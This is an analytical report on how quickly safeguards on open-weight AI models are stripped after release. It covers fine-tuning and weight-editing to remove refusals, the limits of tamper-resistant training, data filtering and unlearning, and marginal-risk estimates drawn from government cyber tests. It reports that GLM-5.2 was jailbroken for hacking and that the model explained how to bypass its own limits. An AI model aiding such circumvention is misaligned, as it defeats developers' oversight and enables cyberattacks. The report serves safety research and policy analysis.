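With the security material removed, K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which it would otherwise have outscored. This is consistent with Moonshot's aim.

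Outsiders can now test the released weights, but they can't repeat the most informative comparison because Moonshot published only one of the two versions. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), based on testing by the American and British governments, came out on 23 July, four days before the original K3's weights. There appears to be no equivalent for K3.1 Pro.

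Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations secure their own software, especially old code that rarely gets a security review. Removing security material may also have made K3.1 Pro worse at this work, since finding a flaw is the first step in fixing it. The published scores don't test this because they cover only attacks.

### No public report of retraining

By early December 2026, a month after the weights came out, there was no public report of anyone training the missing skill back into K3.1 Pro. The same starting model can reach 90.5% with the right material, as Moonshot's uncut version did, but it is not known how much it would cost an outsider to get there from the published weights. Maier's account does not mention Moonshot trying to find out, whereas OpenAI had tried to do so for gpt-oss with its worst-case fine-tuning.

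A month without a reported removal is weak evidence that the safeguard is strong, because few groups could retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, and they would have little to gain. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals already has a model that solves 81% of these tasks, and V4.1-Flash scores higher without any retraining.

Even a successful attempt to restore the model's hacking ability would be hard to recognise. An uploader can show that a model has stopped refusing by running a list of harmful requests, but showing that it has regained 9.5 points requires a demanding hacking test, and Moonshot's test is internal.

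### Training a finished model to resist tampering

Before researchers had much evidence about data filtering, many tried to protect the finished model instead. Tamper-resistant training aims to make a safeguard survive hostile fine-tuning. In one version, the developer repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights each time to make the attack less effective.

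In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) used this approach to block access to weapons-related knowledge and to preserve refusals. They reported that their method was the first to withstand the range of attacks they tried, and concluded that tamper resistance was a tractable problem.

Other teams then got worse results with the same method. Re-evaluations by Qi and colleagues (2024) and Che and colleagues (2025), cited in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly. It also considerably damaged the models, which wrote less fluently and lost unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues left the method out of their experiments because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run.

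Related methods have had similar trouble. "Unlearning" means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) noted that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse it. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* (Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes two simple methods that raised the success rate of attacks on defences of this kind from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

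Part of the problem is how researchers test their own defences. Hossain and colleagues count dozens of proposed defences in recent years, but the papers differ in the attacks they use, their assumptions about the attacker and their measures of success, which makes their results hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran the same nine attacks on 21 models, including some with added defences. Even then, a developer can only show that a defence survived the attacks somebody thought to try, and one other attack that works is enough to defeat it.

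A deeper reason may be that a defence added at the end of training usually hides knowledge that the model still has. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and leaves them largely in place. A little more training can bring them back.

### Filtering from the start

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would be harder to make harmful if it had never learned the dangerous material. They filtered information related to biological threats out of the training data in two steps. First, a program searched each document for terms on a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents in the main training set contained too few of these terms to need further review. Then a small language model trained on labelled examples judged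 whether each remaining document was about the unwanted subject.

The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second step and discarded every document the word list had caught. That removed 8.4% of the main training documents, including many harmless ones.

The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one on the unfiltered data for comparison. The models trained on filtered data did about as well as this one on general tests.

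To measure what the models didn't know, the researchers used a public set of multiple-choice questions. They found that always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that never showed the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

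The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this much better than models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of the strongest post-training defences. Circuit breaking tries to scramble a model's internal processing of harmful material.

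Ten thousand steps is less impressive when converted to dollars. Each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per GPU-hour.

O'Brien and colleagues expect attackers to find training material harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used in their attacks came from a project that had spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests, and the dataset's biology content is fairly harmless. Assembling dangerous material might take rarer expertise. But they add that nobody yet understands how the effort of collecting such material relates to how well fine-tuning on it works, so the $200,000 isn't an estimate of what an attacker would pay.

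The models were also small and not very capable, and the researchers hadn't trained them to hold conversations or use tools. A stronger attack than theirs may exist. Even so, the result has been influential. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, calls curating and filtering training data the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release.

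### Supplying the missing information

Filtered models can still use information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

Adding circuit breaking helped because it made the models worse at using such passages. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, every defence they tested failed, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

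O'Brien and colleagues point out that if a model can find the information with a search tool, a person can usually search for it too, so the model may add little. That seems right when one abstract contains the whole answer. It is less reassuring when the answer is spread over fifty technical papers that a novice couldn't follow, because a capable model could read and explain them all. The models in this study were too weak to show how much that would help.

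They also tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping this would protect them better than leaving them ignorant. Training on the false documents did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that biology-like text helped the models guess.

### Why filtered models are slow to relearn

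The obvious explanation for these results is that a filtered model lacks the information and must acquire it from scratch. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that this can't be the whole explanation. If developers remove every dangerous document, and the remaining documents are independent of the missing ones, then:

I(D; W) = 0

Here D is the excluded data, W is the model's weights and I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. The equation means that the weights contain no information about the particular documents left out, but it does not limit how quickly the model could learn them later.

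The researchers showed this with the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote the unfiltered model's weights without changing its behaviour. Under fine-tuning, it then recovered the material more slowly than the strictly filtered model, even though they had removed no information from it. The speed of relearning can therefore depend partly on how the weights are arranged. An attacker may be able to rearrange them too, so slow relearning under one standard attack doesn't guarantee resistance to others.

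The equation also allows for related knowledge, since a model can learn a lot of relevant chemistry or biology from permitted textbooks even if it has never seen a forbidden paper.

If how easily a model relearns filtered material depends only partly on the information it lacks, developers might be able to make relearning harder directly. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from predicting medical text. They then fine-tuned the model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data did. At 1 billion parameters, this took more than 20 times as much text as it did for a model trained on filtered data without those steps.

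If the same factor applied to the attack in *Deep Ignorance*, which nobody has shown, the computing would cost about $2,000 instead of $100, which a hobbyist could still easily afford. Finding enough text would be harder, because an attacker would need about 6 billion tokens. There are plenty of medical papers, but there may not be that much good material on a narrow and dangerous subject. Glarou and Jaggi found that the trade-off between protection and lost general ability became more favourable in larger models, but going from 1 billion parameters to 3 trillion is a very large extrapolation.

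Developers of biological models, which work with genes and proteins instead of ordinary text, already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites two examples. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and ESM3-open's left out a large set of viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes. Without an unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with, nobody can tell how much of the lost ability came back. Moonshot has an unfiltered version of K3.1 Pro but hasn't released it.

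### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small part of the training data. For example, a model that never reads the papers reporting a particular laboratory finding about a virus is unlikely to work it out from novels and news articles. But a model can pick up general tendencies such as rudeness almost anywhere, and it needs no special knowledge to display them.

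Hacking depends partly on facts, such as the details of known flaws, but much of it is programming skill. A model that can follow how a large program manages its memory, notice a mistake and test a theory about it is useful to the people maintaining that program, and an attacker needs the same abilities. Filtering everything that teaches them out of the training data would remove a lot of ordinary code and produce a poor programming assistant. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that strong coding ability is highly valuable for legitimate work, so developers have reason not to give it up.

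*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) acknowledges that filtering is hard to get right for knowledge with both good and bad uses, but still favours it over the weak alternatives available after training. For hosted models, it suggests giving the public a filtered version and trusted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered one on the missing material, which the researchers expect to be reasonably efficient for the developer but still quite expensive for an attacker. Moonshot could do something similar for vetted security teams, though it couldn't stop a recipient from leaking the weights.

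OpenAI's filtering of the training data for gpt-oss had only a weak effect, which suggests that filtering doesn't guarantee success in biology either. Casper and colleagues note that developers often publish too little about what they removed for anyone to compare such results precisely. One plausible reason for the weak effect is that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by only about half. Scientific facts tend to recur across papers, reviews and textbooks, so half the documents can still contain most of the same facts. Casper and colleagues also suggest that larger models, or models that learn more from each example, may need stricter filtering. The gpt-oss model had 120 billion parameters, about 17 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

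K3.1 Pro had several of these difficulties at once. Moonshot filtered only the later training of a model that already had some hacking ability, and deliberately kept programming tasks that teach skills used in hacking. In *Deep Ignorance*, a filtered model became useful again when given the right document. A model looking for flaws in software usually has the program's source code from the start, which supplies much of the missing information.

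## How the cases compare

Nine models released between 2022 and 2026 are documented well enough to compare. For most of them, the date of the first modified copy comes from a single source, and no independent party has tested that copy.

Two sources from late 2026 improve the record. The noze article *GLM-5.3* reports that Z.ai published the model's weights on 25 August, rather than about 28 August as it had promised. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested public modified copies of several models, including two of Qwen3.8-27B, and also edited models directly, including OLMo-2-32B, a research model from the American institute Ai2.

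Times in the table run from publication of the weights. "No record" means the information is missing, and "self-reported" means the only evidence that a copy works comes from whoever made it.

| Model | Safeguard | Weights published | First public removal | Kind of removal | Cost | Who checked the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | External filter | 22 August 2022 | Immediate | Switching the filter off | None | Not needed |
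| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Data filtering | November 2022 | No record | Fine-tuning | No record | Nobody |
| Llama 2-Chat | Trained refusal | July 2023 | Within about ten months | Fine-tuning | Under $200 in researchers' own work | Gade and colleagues tested one public copy |
| Llama 3 70B | Trained refusal | April 2024 | 20 days, for the first high-quality copy | No record | Under $2.50 in Volkov's own work | No record |
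| OLMo-2-32B | Trained refusal | March 2025 | About 20 months | Weight editing | Minutes on one GPU | Self-reported by Young |
| gpt-oss-20b | Trained refusal, some data filtering | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 13 days | Fine-tuning | About $2,300 (estimate) | Informal tests only |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Trained refusal | 14 August 2026 | About 1 day, from one blog | No record | No record | Self-reported; Young later tested two public copies |
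| GLM-5.3 | Trained refusal | 25 August 2026 | "Within days", from one blog | No record | $1,200 to $4,400 in Anthropic's own work | No record |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Data filtering, in later training only | 4 November 2026 | None reported by early December | None reported | No record | Nobody |

Young's results for Qwen3.8-27B show how much the last column matters. The original model refused 90% of 972 harmful requests. One public copy refused 1.4%, and its average ability stayed within a point of the original's. The other refused 26%, although its maker had reported no refusals in 100 requests. Young used different requests from the maker's and relied on an AI judge that nobody has checked against human ratings of modified models, so the gap may overstate the maker's error. It is unclear whether either copy is the one that appeared on 15 August.

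### What explains the differences

The cases differ most clearly by type of safeguard. The external filter gave no protection once people had the weights, trained refusal usually lasted days or weeks, and nobody has recorded a date for the reversal of data filtering. But only two models in the table had filtered training data, and users of both had alternatives.

Size explains less than one might expect. GLM-5.3 has about 28 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B, and Anthropic spent 2,200 GPU-hours editing it. Young's automated searches on models of 22 to 32 billion parameters took a median of 18 minutes on one GPU with simpler methods, and 81 minutes with a more elaborate one. Compared with the simpler methods, that is a ratio of:

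2,200 / 0.3 ≈ 7,300

The two figures don't cover the same work, since Anthropic was partly learning how to do the job. Even so, a difference of thousands in computing seems to have changed the elapsed time by days. Model size probably has more effect on how many people can run the modified copy.

Better tools are a plausible reason for the shorter intervals in later years. In the dated cases of trained refusal on well-known models, the interval fell from 20 days in 2024 to between 4 and 13 days in 2025 and about one day in 2026, and the automated removal program appeared between the 2025 and 2026 cases. However, the intervals end at different events: the first high-quality copy in 2024, the first copy to reach the press in 2025, and the first copy a blogger noticed in 2026. The decline might be smaller if all three were measured the same way.

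The best evidence about demand comes from OLMo-2-32B, the only one of ten models for which Young found no weight-edited copy posted by an outside party. It was among the easiest to edit, and one simple method cut its refusal rate from 83% to 3.6%. The same method left its successor, Olmo-3.1-32B, with a refusal rate of 65%, yet someone had already posted a copy of the successor that refused only 0.7%.

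Lack of interest is the most likely reason, though tools may have contributed. Olmo-3.1-32B came out in December 2025, just after the automated program, when many people were looking for models to try it on. By then OLMo-2-32B was nine months old. Better tools and greater demand arrived together, and there are too few cases to tell how much each contributed.

### The share of a model's useful life

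One way to put these intervals in proportion is to divide the time to public removal by the time for which people find the model worth using. If removal takes 2 days and the useful life is 180 days:

2 / 180 ≈ 1.1%

For about 1% of the model's life, the protected version is the only one available to the public.

The useful life is the less certain of the two numbers. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 70 days after GLM-5.2, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after Kimi K3. People who always want the newest model might therefore switch after two or three months. Others keep using old models for years, as many did with the first Stable Diffusion.

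| Time to public removal | Useful life of 70 days | 180 days | 730 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 days | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| 13 days | 19% | 7% | 2% |
| 20 days | 29% | 11% | 3% |

A safeguard removed within two days lasts for less than 3% of the model's useful life in every case in the table. The choice of useful life matters more when removal takes longer. Twenty days is a small part of two years but more than a quarter of 70 days, so a safeguard that lasts that long could cover a substantial part of the period when a model is the best available.

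This calculation assumes that use is the same every day. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that the ten largest families of related models grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. If use follows a similar pattern, the first two days account for less than 1% of it.

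A larger omission is that most users never seek a modified copy. Suppose that, once a copy exists, 5% of the model's use moves to it, and that use is spread evenly over 180 days. The share of all use that still has the original safeguards is then:

1 − 0.05 × (1 − 2/180) ≈ 95%

The 5% is invented, because no public data separate the use of modified copies from the use of originals. But the version with the safeguard can be the only one available for just 1% of a model's life and still account for 95% of its use. The 95% is more relevant to accidents and requests made on impulse. Someone determined to cause harm will probably be among the other 5%, and can avoid the safeguard from the second day by using a modified copy.

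### Famous models and failed attempts

The table includes only models that somebody wrote about. Journalists and bloggers write about well-known models, which the most people try to modify, and a removal within a day makes a better story than one after six months. The typical time from release to removal across all open-weight models is therefore probably longer than in the table.

Failed attempts are also missing, because someone who tries to remove a model's refusals and fails has nothing to post. Young is unusual in reporting a failure. One method left Google's Gemma-4-31B refusing 90% of harmful requests, about the same as before, while a different method cut the refusal rate to 0.6%.

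Deletions have the opposite effect because they hide early successes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of a 4chan community that makes fake nude images, looked at image models on one sharing platform and found that 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once but could still be downloaded through other links. A researcher who searched only the original sites a year later would miss many of these models and might date the first removal of safeguards too late.

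### Counting removals that have not happened

OLMo-2-32B had been public for about 600 days when Young searched for copies that others had edited to remove its refusals and found none. If the search missed nothing, the first removal took longer than 600 days. This doesn't show that the refusals resisted attack, because there is no evidence that anyone attacked them. Young then published edited copies, so the first known removal came about 20 months after release.

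Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. These patients' survival times are incomplete, or "censored", and survival analysis is the set of methods for using them. Each of these patients counts as at risk for as long as researchers observed them, then leaves the calculation without being counted as a death.

The same method works for models. Take five invented ones. Modified copies of three appear on days 1, 4 and 20. The other two still have none when observation stops, after 30 days for one and 600 days for the other. On day 1, four of the five models remain unmodified. On day 4, three of the remaining four do, and on day 20, two of the remaining three. The estimated share of models with no public modified copy after day 20 is:

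4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 0.4

The median time to removal is 20 days, when the estimated share of models with safeguards intact first falls below one half. Leaving out the two unfinished cases would lower the median to 4 days and make safeguards look much weaker. Treating day 600 as a removal would also be wrong, because it would imply that every model had lost its safeguards by then.

The Kimi K3.1 Pro case is still unfinished after one month. Llama 2-Chat's first modified copy certainly exists, but it could have appeared at any time in a period of about ten months. The gpt-oss case has the same kind of uncertainty over a narrower interval of 4 to 13 days. Survival analysis can handle both unfinished cases and events known only to fall between two dates.

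The standard calculation assumes that models no longer under observation are as likely to be modified later as those still being observed. That is doubtful for a model that people have abandoned for a better one, since the chance that anyone will modify it may fall almost to zero. An analyst could treat replacement as a separate way for observation to end, or compare only models with similar numbers of downloads, but neither is practical with nine cases.

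### Whether removal is getting harder

Young compared five pairs of older and newer models, released 9 to 23 months apart, and found that safeguards were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer models. Young used the same limited search for each edit and measured how many harmful requests the edited model still refused.

The results varied by model family and by method. With the simpler methods, the newer OLMo model's refusal rate after editing was 37 percentage points higher than its predecessor's, while the newer Mistral model's was about one point lower. With the more elaborate method, the newer Gemma model's rate was 26 points lower than the older one's, and Qwen3.8-27B's was 34 points higher than Qwen2.5-32B's.

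Some of these differences are due to chance. When Young repeated the edits on the smallest pair of models with a different random starting point, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9 points, and in one case by 25. Most of the larger models were edited only once with each method, so only the OLMo increase with the simpler methods is clearly larger than this variation. Some newer models also refused more before they were edited. The unedited Mistral model's refusal rate rose from 56% to 74% between versions, but that rise does not show how well the refusals withstand editing.

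A determined person may be able to reduce a model's refusal rate further than a limited search does. Young's best edits of Qwen3.8-27B and Olmo-3.1-32B still refused 14% and 11% of requests, respectively, but other people had already posted copies that refused 1.4% and 0.7%. Anyone who wanted a compliant copy of either model could download one, even though these two newer models seemed more resistant to some methods.

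### What a sound dataset would record

The best way to avoid selection bias is to choose the models before anyone knows what will happen to them. Researchers could include every open-weight release from a fixed list of developers and search for modified copies of each on the same schedule. If they found none for a model, they would record the date of the last search. Regular searches would also catch copies that later disappear.

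Commey proposes recording four dates for each model: when it was announced, when hosted access began, when the weights were published, and when particular kinds of users could run it. A timeline of removals would add the dates of the first modified copy, the first version for ordinary hardware and the first independent test. These dates need checking against original records. For GLM-5.3, a modified copy posted on 29 August would have appeared one day after the promised release date but four days after the reported one.

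Hugging Face's timestamps can also mislead. Google's developers created the page for Gemma-4-31B on 11 March 2026, but its public history begins on 2 April, so measuring from the creation date would add 22 days to any interval. Laufer and colleagues note that the site gave every model uploaded before 2 March 2022 that date as its creation date. They also found that a third of models had no documentation page. Links between a modified model and its original depend on tags, so a search could easily miss an untagged copy.

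Every entry would need the model's refusal rate before modification. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, so there were no refusals to remove on those tasks. CAISI called the same model's safeguards mixed and found that they allowed help with developing attacks on software. A single refusal rate covering all subjects would hide such a weakness.

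For the modified copy, the dataset would record the kind of removal, its cost, the hardware needed, the refusal rate and the ability retained. It would keep outside tests separate from the maker's claims. Young recommends using requests from more than one source, at least two automatic judges, and people to check a sample of the answers, especially where the judges disagree. The dataset should also include failed attempts, with the time and money spent on them. Otherwise, a model that fifty skilled people had failed to modify would look the same as one that nobody had tried to modify.

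## What fast removal means for marginal-risk analysis

How quickly someone removes a model's safeguards is, on its own, weak evidence of how much harm will follow. Removal on the first day may change nothing if people could already get an equally capable model without safeguards. But if the new model is far better than anything they had before, years of misuse may follow even if the safeguards last a month. Marginal-risk analysis tries to distinguish these cases by estimating how much a release adds to the harm people could already do.

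### Six steps, and where safeguards fit

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) divides marginal-risk analysis into six steps and works through two examples. The table shows the steps for one of these examples, fake intimate images of real people.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | Fake intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
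| 2. Existing risk | How much of this happens without open-weight models | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already existed; people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Platforms can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open-weight models add | Non-experts can easily make images of a specific person |
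| 5. Ease of defence | How well defences can adapt | Stopping the spread of general image models isn't feasible, but acting against versions built for this purpose is |
| 6. Uncertainty | What the conclusion depends on | Released models stay usable even if later ones have robust safeguards |

They concluded that open-weight models added considerable risk in this case. They judged the added risk to be low in their other example, automated searches for software flaws, and knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded with open-weight models. They wrote this in February 2024, long before models like GLM-5.3. They also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps.

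The framework has no separate step for a developer's own safeguards. The "existing defences" in step 3 are things like spam filters and laws. Earlier in the paper, Kapoor and colleagues note that users can fine-tune away trained refusals. In the framework, refusals matter mainly at step 4, because the risk a model adds depends on whether people use the original or a version with its refusals removed. Any assumption about how long refusals will last belongs in step 6.

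The safeguards on hosted models also matter at step 4 if the analyst compares publishing the weights with offering only hosted access. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the hosted version would be safe, since people can get past its safeguards too.

### Putting removal into the sum

A simple formula shows how much depends on who gets a modified copy:

added risk = q × (risk with safeguards removed) + (1 − q) × (risk with safeguards in place) − (risk that existed anyway)

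Here q is the share of would-be misusers who obtain a modified copy. Suppose "risk" means the chance that one such person causes serious harm within a year. With invented numbers, let that be 10% with a modified copy, 3% with the original model and 2% without the new model at all. The added risk in percentage points is then:

10q + 3(1 − q) − 2 = 1 + 7q

Before anyone posts a modified copy of a model, perhaps a fifth of determined misusers can remove the model's refusals themselves, and no casual misusers can. After a copy is posted, nine in ten determined misusers might have it, but only one in twenty casual misusers might, because most casual misusers never look for one.

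| Would-be misusers | q before a public copy | Added risk | q after | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determined | 0.20 | 2.4 points | 0.90 | 7.3 points |
| Casual | 0 | 1.0 point | 0.05 | 1.35 points |

The example gives both groups the same chances of causing harm so that only q differs. In reality, a casual user would be much less likely than a skilled group to carry out a difficult attack.

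The hardware needed to run large models keeps q down. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expected that training GLM-5.2 to accept any request would be trivial, but that running it privately would take eight high-end data-centre chips. Saxe also expected smaller versions to reduce that cost and an underground market to sell access. Both would raise q among people with little money or skill.

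Delaying removal makes little difference to determined misusers unless the delay is very long. If the model is useful for 180 days and a public copy without the safeguards appears after 2, their average q over the whole period is about 0.89, and the added risk is 7.2 points. If the copy takes 20 days to appear, q falls to 0.82 and the added risk to 6.8 points. A safeguard that lasts ten times as long therefore reduces the added risk by only about 7%. Whether someone will remove the refusals early in the model's life matters much more to the analysis than the exact day.

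### Refusals that hardly get in the way

Removing safeguards matters even less if the original model already helps with most harmful requests. Several tests suggest that recent open-weight models already help with most harmful hacking requests. NIST reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks when the American and British governments tested it in July 2026. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes users of Russian-language forums discussing how easy it was to jailbreak GLM-5.2 for hacking. Some had got the model to explain how to bypass its own limits.

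If the risk with safeguards in place were 9% instead of 3%, the formula would become 7 + q. The first public copy would then raise the added risk from determined misusers by only 0.7 points, from 7.2 to 7.9, because the original release would already have added most of the risk.

The balance may be different in biology, where developers have more reason to train models to refuse and legitimate users need dangerous detail less. But NIST found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with. For each kind of misuse, an analyst therefore needs a separate estimate of the risk with safeguards in place.

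### Comparing modified models with modified models

Since q is high for determined misusers, testing only the original model is a poor way to measure the risk from them. In the first example, the original model adds 1 percentage point (3% − 2%), while the real figure after removal is 7.3 points. OpenAI avoided this mistake in its worst-case study of gpt-oss by testing a version without refusals and with extra training.

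The other side of the comparison needs the same treatment. Suppose people can already download an older open-weight model with its refusals removed, and that a misuser who has it poses a risk of 8%. If nine in ten determined misusers have that copy and the rest remain at 2%, the risk that existed anyway is:

0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 2% = 7.4%

With the new model it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 3% = 9.3%, so the release adds 1.9 percentage points. Comparing a modified new model with an unmodified old one would put the increase at 7.3 points, nearly four times as much.

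An analyst can often download a copy of the older model with its refusals already removed. Giving it the extra training and tools that a determined group might add takes more work, and OpenAI did that only for gpt-oss.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The risk that would exist without an open-weight model also depends on what closed models can do and how well their safeguards work. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. In AISI's internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

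The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. NIST also found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. The main simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives this result less weight because it had only a few such networks and because a model may stall through poor planning rather than poor hacking.

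AISI adds that its setup probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it didn't try to maximize their performance. They were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

It is less clear that the gap has kept shrinking. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large advances that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. NIST's estimate for the same model was about four months. The estimates combine different tests, so a difference of two or three months between them doesn't establish a trend.

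AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. If the gap is four months (about 120 days) and the open-weight model's refusals last two days after release, the refusals extend the preparation time by less than 2%.

A four-month gap also means that a new open-weight model seldom has an ability that no earlier model had. It mainly adds unsupervised access. How much risk that adds depends on how often companies running closed models catch misuse, which a comparison of hacking scores can't measure.

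### The joint test of Kimi K3

In the American and British test, Kimi K3 was better at hacking than the best earlier open-weight model but worse than the leading closed models, so whether it adds risk depends on which of them it is compared with. On ExploitBench, which tests building working attacks, NIST reports a score of 32% for K3 and 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading closed American models.

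The average hides one complete success in K3's ten attempts at the simulated network. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If it were 10% and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts would be:

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

On a real network, though, the first failures might alert someone. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was built to contain a route to the end. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it a way in.

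The testers also called the results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, so its overall hacking score is based on ExploitBench alone. They switched off the American models' separate safeguards, and K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The results are therefore a fair guide to what K3 could do without refusals, but not to what it could do after further training in hacking.

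### When each release becomes the next one's baseline

Comparing each new model only with the previous modified one can miss risk that builds up over several releases. In the invented example, the release added 1.9 points. Five such releases in a row would add 9.5 points, but each analysis would show an increase of only 1.9. Wallace and colleagues raised this concern about their own comparison of gpt-oss with its rivals.

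In the summer of 2026, for example, Kimi K3 raised the open-weight record on ExploitBench from 24% to 32%, and Z.ai then reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 nearly matches the one from the joint test, so the scores are probably comparable. GLM-5.3 scored about 22 points above K3 and 30 points above the best open-weight model at the start of the summer, a gain that the two releases made within 70 days.

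A developer can argue that withholding a model does little good when a slightly weaker one has already been downloaded thousands of times. That argument is reasonable for a model that scores no higher than its rivals. It is much weaker for the leading developer, whose release sets the level that others can then cite. If every company promises only to stay within the existing range, one company that breaks the promise raises the limit for all of them.

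Kapoor and colleagues' wording partly avoids the problem of a moving baseline. In the second step of their framework, analysts assess the risk "absent open foundation models", which means without any open-weight models, not just without the latest one. On that reading, all 9.5 points count as added risk. The baseline moves when analysts apply the framework to one release at a time, which the paper allows because it lets them choose other points of comparison.

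One practical answer is to report both the change since the last comparable model and the change since a fixed date. Comparisons with a fixed date need care because defences change too. If software companies fix flaws faster than they did in January, the same hacking ability does less damage, and adding up test scores would exaggerate the growth in risk. A cumulative figure also isn't enough for a developer to decide what to do. Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework can't determine release decisions by itself, because it doesn't weigh the risks against the benefits of publishing a model or the downsides of withholding it.

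### Warnings, and Lambert's reply

GLM-5.3 soon became the centre of a dispute over whether the added risk had led to actual harm. Fasano and colleagues had concluded on 29 September that the model's "lax safeguards significantly increase the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had warned in August about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

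Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, replied on the blog Interconnects on 6 October that the predicted damage hadn't arrived, an argument he repeats in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of hacking ability that made Claude Mythos Preview seem so dangerous in April, and that its weights had been public for over a month, but there was "little public evidence that much has changed". He also argued that the world would have been more or less fine if the weights of Mythos itself had become public in April. He thought there would have been more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break.

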